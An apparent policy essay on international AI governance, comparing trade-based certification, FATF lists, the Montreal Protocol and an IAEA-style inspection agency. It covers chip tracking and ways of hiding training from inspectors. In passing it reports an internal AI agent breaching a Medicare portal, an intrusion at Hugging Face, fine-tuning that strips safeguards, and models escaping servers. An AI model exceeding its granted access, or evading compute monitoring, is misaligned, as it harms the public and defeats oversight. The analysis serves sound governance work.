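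The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

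Britain cannot yet compel much of this even at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The institute depends on developers' goodwill, which the third guardrail would have to change. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing.

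The G20's great advantage over the OECD and the G7 is that it includes both the United States and China, but this also means that both must agree on the text. In September 2026, at a meeting in North Carolina, the G20 adopted *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which opens with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. The accompanying objectives (G20, 2026) are voluntary. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that every member, including China and Russia, backed the framework. Members agreed to prefer existing regulators to new AI watchdogs, though they still differed widely on safety, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The United States had earlier rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control" over AI, as Deccan Herald reported from the 2025 summit,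 which President Trump boycotted.

A voluntary declaration is therefore the most likely result in Manchester. It could still help if it were specific. The slow warning to Australia about the Medicare breach suggests that it could start with incident reporting. Unlike "quick to report incidents", a promise to notify a named government contact within, say, 72 hours would be easy to understand and embarrassing to break.

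### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes backing safety rules with an economic penalty, under which countries that fail to regulate their developers would lose access to AI markets. Two of the paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft.

An International AI Organization would set minimum standards together with national regulators and companies. It would then audit countries, checking, for example, whether Brazil had put the standards into law and had a regulator able to enforce them. That regulator, not the organization, would oversee Brazilian developers. This would keep trade secrets away from foreign inspectors, which matters because some tests of a frontier model require access to its inner workings. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies.

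One possible standard would require three kinds of licence. A company that trains models with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need one licence for itself and another for each such model. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not rent compute to unlicensed developers. The two limits are roughly consistent, since 1,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the FLOP limit as algorithms improve.

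Developers would have to submit their plans before training, so the licence would apply even to a model that never went on sale, and trade law has no equivalent requirement.

Members would impose the penalty through their own laws. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country and stop selling that country advanced chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues argue that WTO exceptions would permit both measures. They also borrow a rule from existing export-control groups, under which no member may sell what another has refused to sell.

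Punishing another country is expensive, so each government would rather leave it to the others. The paper therefore suggests that countries should have to impose the trade restrictions to be certified themselves. If Canada went on buying from an uncertified country, it would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be the default, and governments would have to organise to avoid it.

How well the threat of losing market access works depends on who has joined. Suppose the safety rules would cost Brazil's AI industry $1 billion a year, and the industry exports $10 billion. If members buy only 5 per cent of those exports, Brazil would lose $0.5 billion by staying out, so it stays out. If they buy 60 per cent, it would lose $6 billion, so it joins. The penalty also shrinks when members leave, and Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade that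 would weaken or end the agreement.

They also cite evidence that treaties backed by trade and finance provisions achieve the most. The underlying review, by Hoffman and colleagues (2022), supports this only in part. It synthesised 224 studies and found that treaties *about* trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while most others did not. For security and environmental treaties, it found only that enforcement mechanisms had the potential to help, so the individual precedents are a better guide.

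### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but national regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can impose penalties. If the FAA finds that a country falls short of the international standards, that country's airlines can lose the right to fly to the United States or, more commonly, to add new flights there.

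Large countries have responded to this pressure. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India had hired more inspectors. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, and Mexico changed its aviation law in the meantime. Poorer countries also get help. After a 2016 audit found problems in the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

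Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation had 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, when governments founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Jet engines, radar and better navigation account for some unknown part of this improvement.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder test, because the regulator that failed was that of the leading aircraft-making country. The FAA had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing. Two crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March. Foreign regulators can evidently close their markets to the leading country's product within days, but they acted only after the second crash.

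### The financial grey and black lists

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and later added the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has no founding treaty. Its members write recommendations, of which there are now forty. They also send experts to review one another's laws and grade countries on eleven outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their money. A country with serious weaknesses that promises to fix them goes on the "grey list". The worst cases go on the "black list", and the FATF asks all countries to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them. The FATF cannot fine anyone. Most of the harm to a listed country comes from banks, which find customers there riskier and more expensive to serve.

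A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. A 2016 study of bank payments by Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a milder effect, with listed countries receiving up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad and sending as many as before. The capital-flow estimate deserves some caution because grey-listed countries often have other problems that would deter investors anyway.

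Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries had laws that complied with FATF's forty recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But the FATF review behind those figures gave 97 per cent of the 120 countries it had assessed only low or moderate marks for getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering in practice. Under an AI regime, a government could similarly copy the model law and open a licensing office, but approve every application.

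Political power also influences which countries the FATF lists. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on the grey list. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but over the next two years it rejected Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. Blacklisting also has little effect on a state that has already lost most of its trade. The FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, yet according to the FBI, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025.

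### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The treaty could take effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the trade bans closed a large market to non-members from the beginning. Today every UN member belongs, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals covered.

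Trade limits were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol worked. Chemical companies also developed profitable substitutes for ozone-depleting substances, and rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Nobody has a profitable substitute for frontier AI, although a certification regime could imitate the fund by sharing access to safe models.

The treaty's members also had to consider whether to ban products that outsiders made with CFCs but that no longer contained any, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, since a circuit board looks the same whatever solvent cleaned it. The import bans that Trager and colleagues propose, on goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI, would face the same difficulty on a much larger scale. A customs officer can't tell which model wrote the software in a car's brakes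 or designed its door handles. Refusing the AI service itself, or a product sold openly as AI, is much more practical.

Violations of the CFC ban also leave traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret AI training run releases nothing into the air that monitoring stations in other countries could measure.

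### Where the penalty would fail

The threat of losing market access is weakest against the countries whose compliance matters most. In 2022, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce, private investors put $47.4 billion into AI in the United States, more than the $39.7 billion for the other fourteen countries on their chart combined. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, members would have to give up American models and chips, and few would. In theory members have some leverage, because American companies rely on Taiwanese chip factories and on Dutch machines that no other country can make. But Taiwan and the Netherlands also rely on the United States for their defence. In practice the United States and China would have to support the regime, and the penalty would then be useful mainly for making other countries comply.

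Open-weight models also escape market-access penalties, because the developer has no sales of the model to lose and users can download it without going through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Members could still threaten to block the developer's paid products or cut its supply of chips, but they would have to do so before it released the weights, because copies already downloaded would keep working.

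The proposal covers only "civilian" AI, which excludes systems built under direct state authority for purposes such as defence or intelligence. National laws often make the same exclusion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act excludes systems sold only for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar exemptions recur across its sample. Trager and colleagues defend the omission on practical grounds, arguing that companies build most frontier AI, that arms control is slow, and that rules for civilian AI would indirectly make military systems safer because the two share technology. This was a sensible place to start in 2023, but it leaves a gap that matters for loss of control, since a model that escapes from an army's servers is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company's. It also gives a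 government an easy way to protect a favoured developer, by moving that developer's riskiest project into the defence ministry.

Economic penalties are also slow. Mexico took more than two years to regain its rating after it was downgraded. Certification can act sooner than a trade dispute, because auditors look for weak oversight before anything has gone wrong. If the regime had existed in 2026, auditors could have asked whether any American regulator checked how developers contain their agents during tests. A poor answer would have warned the United States before the Medicare breach. But a country that passes its audit can still have a catastrophic accident, and cutting its exports afterwards would not undo an epidemic. The threat of a penalty has to change behaviour before an accident, which requires auditors to notice the problem in time.

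### Who should write the rules

Aviation specialists wrote the safety standards for air travel, and environmental negotiators set the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs. Airports and customs offices enforced these rules through economic pressure. These precedents support using market access to enforce AI rules that a technical body has written.

Economic forums can write rules about some severe risks. The FATF began as a G7 project, and its recommendations cover the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. But those rules concern money, which finance ministries understand and banks can check. Equivalent rules for AI would need people who can judge a test for biological misuse or find a flaw in an agent's containment. The Hiroshima code already lists the right dangers, but the OECD's staff could not judge whether any company's tests for them are good.

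The G7 or the G20 could nonetheless create a body with that expertise without waiting for a treaty, much as the G7 created the FATF. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts abroad would be the obvious source of staff. The body could begin by reviewing national regulators and publishing grades, and its members could add trade restrictions once enough large markets had joined. Its reviews would matter only if the United States and China let outsiders examine how their regulators supervise frontier developers, which neither country has agreed to do.

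## An inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

Unlike the economic forums, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has specialists who enter countries' facilities, take measurements and report their findings to governments. States founded it in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed it, to promote nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, suggested a similar agency for AI.

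The IAEA gets most of its access from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. The other members promised never to acquire any and agreed to place all their nuclear material under inspection. The five nuclear powers allow inspections only where they choose.

### How nuclear safeguards work

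Safeguards begin with a declaration by the state. If Finland decided to build a plant that makes reactor fuel, it would have to tell the IAEA straight away and describe the plant's layout, the material it would hold and how that material would move through it. An older rule did not require this until 180 days before the first material arrived. Inspectors use the description to decide where to measure, and visit to check that the building matches it.

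Once the plant is running, its operator keeps accounts of the uranium. If the plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg, it should have 450 kg left. If inspectors find 446 kg, the 4 kg difference is called "material unaccounted for". Small gaps are normal because scales are imperfect and material sticks to pipes, so inspectors must judge whether a gap is too big for these causes to explain. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* warns that someone might hide a theft within the expected error, or steal a little at a time.

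Between visits, cameras record the storage areas. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors don't have to measure its contents again if the seal is intact. During an inspection, they count and weigh items, compare the operator's books with the country's reports and take samples for analysis. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at more than 1,300 sites.

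Inspectors use a measure called a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone could possibly make a bomb. They also estimate how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts if the rest of the weapon were ready. An older edition of the IAEA glossary lists corresponding goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a theft. These goals apply unless the agency has already concluded that a country has no secret programme.

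| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

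The agency's target time for detecting the diversion of weapons-usable metal is longer than the time needed to shape that metal into bomb components. A state that had secretly prepared everything else could therefore finish a bomb before the next inspection. Safeguards deter such a state mainly by making it likely that someone will notice its earlier preparations.

Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every country it inspects. For a long time its conclusions covered only material that countries had declared, and inspectors missed a secret programme that Iraq ran in the late 1980s. The agency began an overhaul in 1993, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In a country that accepts the protocol, the IAEA can eventually conclude that *all* nuclear material is in peaceful use. According to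 an EU statement to the agency's board, 75 countries have this stronger conclusion and 63 are still under evaluation.

If inspectors find a serious problem, the director general reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. The board can declare the country in breach and refer it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot fine anyone or impose sanctions itself.

### Belfield's agency and the Secure Chips Agreement

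In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) worked out what an AI equivalent of the IAEA might look like. The paper is dated September 2024 but appeared online only in July 2025.

Under the plan, governments would first require companies to give notice before any very large training run, and later to show in advance that the run is acceptably safe. AI safety institutes in several countries would test the resulting models, compare their methods and agree on the best ones. An International AI Agency would turn the agreed methods into common standards and check that countries and companies follow them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology, for example by helping members acquire skills and computing infrastructure.

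The agency would start with light monitoring, with staff checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised and comparing those policies with what outside testers found. It would then monitor chips remotely, and later audit the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, auditors might open only randomly chosen racks and look for signs of tampering. Belfield regards full inspections as a distant goal, since the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s.

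Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Belfield's agency would inspect companies and data centres directly, which would make it harder for a government to pass a good law and then not enforce it.

The penalty for refusing would come from a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. The NPT forbids its members to export nuclear material to a country without safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would likewise sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency judged compliant. For example, chipmakers could not ship 50,000 chips to a new data centre in the United Arab Emirates until the country had rules for frontier developers and let the agency check them.

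Belfield argues that this threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so nobody can stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. This is convincing for a country that wants to compete with the best American models, but less so for one that only wants a fixed dangerous ability, such as help with making a virus. An old chip still performs as many operations as it did when new, and better algorithms make those operations more useful.

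### Export controls and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Secure Chips Agreement would build on existing export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and some of its allies later joined. Belfield, describing these controls as they stood in 2024, calls them the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. However, their purpose was to hold back a rival, and China could not escape them by regulating its developers well, which the agreement would allow, at least in principle.

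Belfield would make the change in stages. Chipmakers and the largest buyers would first record every sale in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each owner would then be responsible for passing a chip on lawfully, and auditors would make random checks. New chips would later carry security features that make them harder to misuse. Members would not refuse chips to countries that rejected the agency's rules until the last stage.

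Chip smuggling shows why a registry is needed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips.

Belfield lists the Wassenaar Arrangement among the precedents. Since 1996 its members, now 42 countries, have agreed on lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, including some electronics. But Wassenaar is much weaker than the proposed chips agreement. Each member decides for itself whether to license a sale, and one may sell what another has refused to sell. Wassenaar has no inspectors, and buyers do not gain access by adopting safety rules. Members can change the lists only by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can veto any change. China is not a member. A chips agreement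 would need binding rules and a membership built around the few places that make the chips and their components: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands.

Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fears of espionage. The NPT, by contrast, was supported by both the United States and the Soviet Union. Excluding China would make the agency easier to set up but much less useful. It could not, for example, have inspected the training of the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in July 2026, which came from a Chinese developer.

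### Counting chips and finding data centres

An AI inspectorate would have to track new chips, find any that countries had hidden, and check that known chips were used only for permitted work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for doing this and examines where each method stops working.

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow each serial number to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today, and in the worst case members could halt production. Governments have not yet agreed to this kind of tracking.

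Chips already sold are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to locate it. Epoch AI has matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, although it looked only for the largest buildings.

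Countries would declare their data centres when they joined, and inspectors would search for undeclared ones. Satellites are good at finding large ones. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below that.

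Satellites alone could detect a secret attempt to match the newest models but might miss an attempt to match those of a few years ago. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the site runs at 40 per cent of that speed, the same training would take 58 days with 10,000 chips and about 19 months with 1,000. A government that deliberately hid its site could conceal a larger one, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records, informants and intelligence agencies would help to detect hidden sites, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much.

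### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would need to tell training a model from running one, because a data centre that serves customers could also be used to train a banned model. Large-scale training usually makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while running a finished model needs only small groups of chips to work together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) therefore proposes letting inspectors limit the connections between chips, so that a data centre could still serve customers but would be poor at large training runs. The distinction is getting less clear, however, because some newer training consists largely of running a model many times and rewarding its best answers.

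Inspectors could also ask the operator to declare each job, and could rerun some jobs to check whether the results match. For training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would repeat a few of the stretches of training between copies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared jobs account for that traffic. These methods are still being researched, and they work only on chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a developer could discover a better algorithm in a secret data centre and use it to train a model there.

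Some of the checking could happen inside the chip. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 at the factory, and the chip can use it to sign a record of the software it started with. Cloud customers already use this feature to check that nobody has tampered with the machines they rent. A treaty would need much stronger safeguards, because the inspected government would own the chips and could take them apart in a well-equipped laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between commercial products and treaty needs is substantial but narrowing.

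A signed reply can also help locate a chip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt sends a chip a question and receives the answer two milliseconds later, the chip must be within 300 km of the server. Other designs would disable a chip unless an outside authority kept renewing its licence, or require several governments to approve a training run before it could start. Belfield expects such features to take years to develop.

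For now, the dependable tools are established ones: on-site inspectors, cameras, seals, power meters and shutting chips down. Scher and colleagues propose that operators turn off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and that inspectors confirm the chips stay off. This could work today, but it would be very expensive for a company using its chips lawfully. Better methods matter mainly because they would lower the cost of an agreement enough for it to be accepted.

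### Where the analogy with uranium breaks down

The supply of AI chips is easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters monitor, while one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. Chips are also easier to count than powder or gas, but harder to find because they leave no radioactive traces. They are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than uranium itself, because a data centre can reuse them for different purposes, so inspectors would need to check how chips are used as well as count them.

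The biggest difference between AI and nuclear material is that people can copy model weights. Safety training offers little protection once the weights are out. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues in which further training on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a commercial model's safeguards. Gomes still favours an agency similar to the IAEA, with checks built into the chips that run open-weight models. Those checks might eventually cover new data centres, but not the older chips and home computers that can already run smaller models. An inspection agency would therefore have to stop a dangerous model before its release, and preferably before its training.

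The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays about the same from year to year, while the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls. If the plutonium requirement fell as fast as that cost does in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, the IAEA's 8 kg threshold would become 800 grams after two years and 80 grams after four. An AI agency would have to keep lowering its thresholds to cover the same dangers, which would mean inspecting more and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first. Belfield admits that the plan would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, ended the need for huge data centres. Inspection is therefore better at delaying the spread of a dangerous ability than at preventing it permanently.

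Critics also object that governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most frontier AI. But the IAEA inspects privately owned nuclear power stations in Japan, and Belfield expects an AI agency to deal with only five to ten companies because frontier training is so expensive. The companies' models and code are more valuable secrets than anything in an ordinary power station, so inspectors would need strict limits on what they could see and take away.

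The NPT's division between nuclear powers and everyone else would be a poor model for AI. The treaty concentrates inspections on countries without nuclear weapons, but the most dangerous AI work is likely to happen in the United States and China. An agency that copied the NPT would inspect data centres closely in countries such as Finland, but in the two leading countries only by invitation. Belfield's agency would cover American companies from the beginning, so the United States would have to accept more oversight than it does under the NPT.

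Even a perfect count of chips would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the fault lay in how OpenAI supervised its agent. Inspectors would have found a known company using its chips for ordinary work. An AI agency would therefore need to check safety inside declared facilities as well as search for secret ones. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) points to another part of the IAEA that would have been useful, a centre that spreads information quickly in a nuclear emergency and lets countries ask for help. Governments could set up such a centre for AI without solving any of the verification problems.

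### What happened in Iran, Syria and Russia

Wasil uses Iran to show what inspectors can achieve and the limits of their power. In the late 1990s and early 2000s Iran ran a secret nuclear programme, which Iranian whistleblowers exposed. The IAEA investigated, found Iran in breach and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. These led to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and the deal weakened.

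Iran's case has become much worse since Wasil wrote in November 2024. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach, for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. The same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, the United States joined on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

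The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 per cent enrichment, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month.

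In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Inspectors returned to most of the undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones. Iran ended the agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), Iran argued that continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The director general, Rafael Grossi, answered that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on those threats ending. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped.

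Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi asked Iran for immediate access at a Security Council meeting in October 2026. A month later, the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for, and the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, according to Murphy (2026) in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, according to a confidential agency report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding his country responsible meant blaming the victim, according to the state broadcaster's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

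Detection had worked fairly well in Iran, at least for declared material, but governments failed in how they used the information. The board's finding did not bring Iran back into compliance, and the bombing, whatever damage it did to the programme, left inspectors knowing much less than before. A country that accepts AI inspections would want some assurance that its rivals will not use the reports to choose targets.

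Wasil's examples from Syria and Russia concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked stronger action. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia was using chemical weapons in its war in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the organisation's governing council, but there was no official investigation. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the organisation depends on powerful governments for enforcement, and an AI agency that relied on the Security Council would have the same weakness.

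The Secure Chips Agreement would avoid part of this enforcement problem, because the countries that make chips could stop selling them without a UN Security Council vote. That would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips. It would do little against the United States, which leads the supply chain, and its effect on China would shrink as Chinese chip factories improved.

Wasil still thinks inspection could be useful. Compliance rises and falls with politics, and an AI agreement might need to hold only long enough for researchers to learn how to control more advanced systems. On that view, an agreement that worked for ten years and then collapsed could still have been worth making. But its collapse would be dangerous if countries had kept their chips and could resume training within days.

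### Whether governments agree on the danger

The IAEA's founders had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and lists the lack of similar agreement about the dangers of AI among the common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI". Even after the bombings, countries did not immediately agree on international control. In 1946 the United States proposed it for dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues arguing that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. China could see an AI agency run by American allies and backed by American chips in much the same way.

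In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023), two researchers at the London think tank Chatham House, rejected a nuclear model for AI. Central to their case was that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI. They feared that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. They also argued that inspectors can control nuclear weapons because these need rare materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is software that spreads easily.

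Events since then have weakened the argument about evidence but have not refuted it. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed that loss of control can happen on a small scale, but not that a catastrophe is likely. Governments have become more worried, and 21 of them have called for a new international body, but the G20's members still differ widely on safety. Afina and Lewis were right that governments would be slow to accept intrusive inspections without a shared fear. But waiting for proof would be risky. The IAEA took more than a decade to develop its main inspection system, even though Hiroshima had already shown the danger of nuclear weapons.

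They recommended two other models. One was a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, and the UN has since created something close to it. The other was a regulator that approves AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Such a regulator would be useful for products on sale, but if its powers began only at release, it would have had no authority over the internal agent that entered the Medicare portal.

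Belfield makes a good case that inspectors could monitor the largest training runs, even though AI is software. These runs need enormous buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips from very few suppliers, all of which inspectors can find and count. Finished open-weight models are harder to inspect because they can be copied. An agency with Chinese consent could inspect the data centre where Z.ai trains its next model, but not the computers of everyone who downloads the model.

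## Weapons conventions and the misuse of AI for biological and chemical attack

Governments could ban a harmful use of AI, regardless of who owns the computer, instead of inspecting data centres. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already work this way. Their members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer biological or chemical weapons, whatever tools they have.

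Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose. An army may keep a little nerve agent to test gas masks, and a vaccine laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria, but neither may do so to prepare an attack. This definition also covers weapons that nobody has invented yet. In 2022 a small American drug company reported that its molecule-design software had generated 40,000 possible toxic agents in under six hours. Some were new and not on any government's list, but making one as a weapon would still break the chemical convention.

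### What the chemical inspectors can do

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can send inspectors to any of its 193 members. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), its founders modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Like that agency, the OPCW starts with declarations from its members. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. If a German factory makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, Germany must declare the factory. Above 200 tonnes, inspectors may visit to check that the declaration is accurate.

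Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site. Inspectors have to give only 12 hours' notice, and the accused state cannot refuse, although it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours. No member used this right in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

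By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. They have had less success with weapons that states conceal. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017.

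### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention requires no declarations and provides for no inspections. Members have agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but many send none. In 2022 the members enlarged the secretariat from three people to four. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation.

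The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Defectors eventually exposed the programme, as Wasil and colleagues point out. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* lists Russia and North Korea as having active offensive programmes. Both belong to the convention, and Russia denies the charge.

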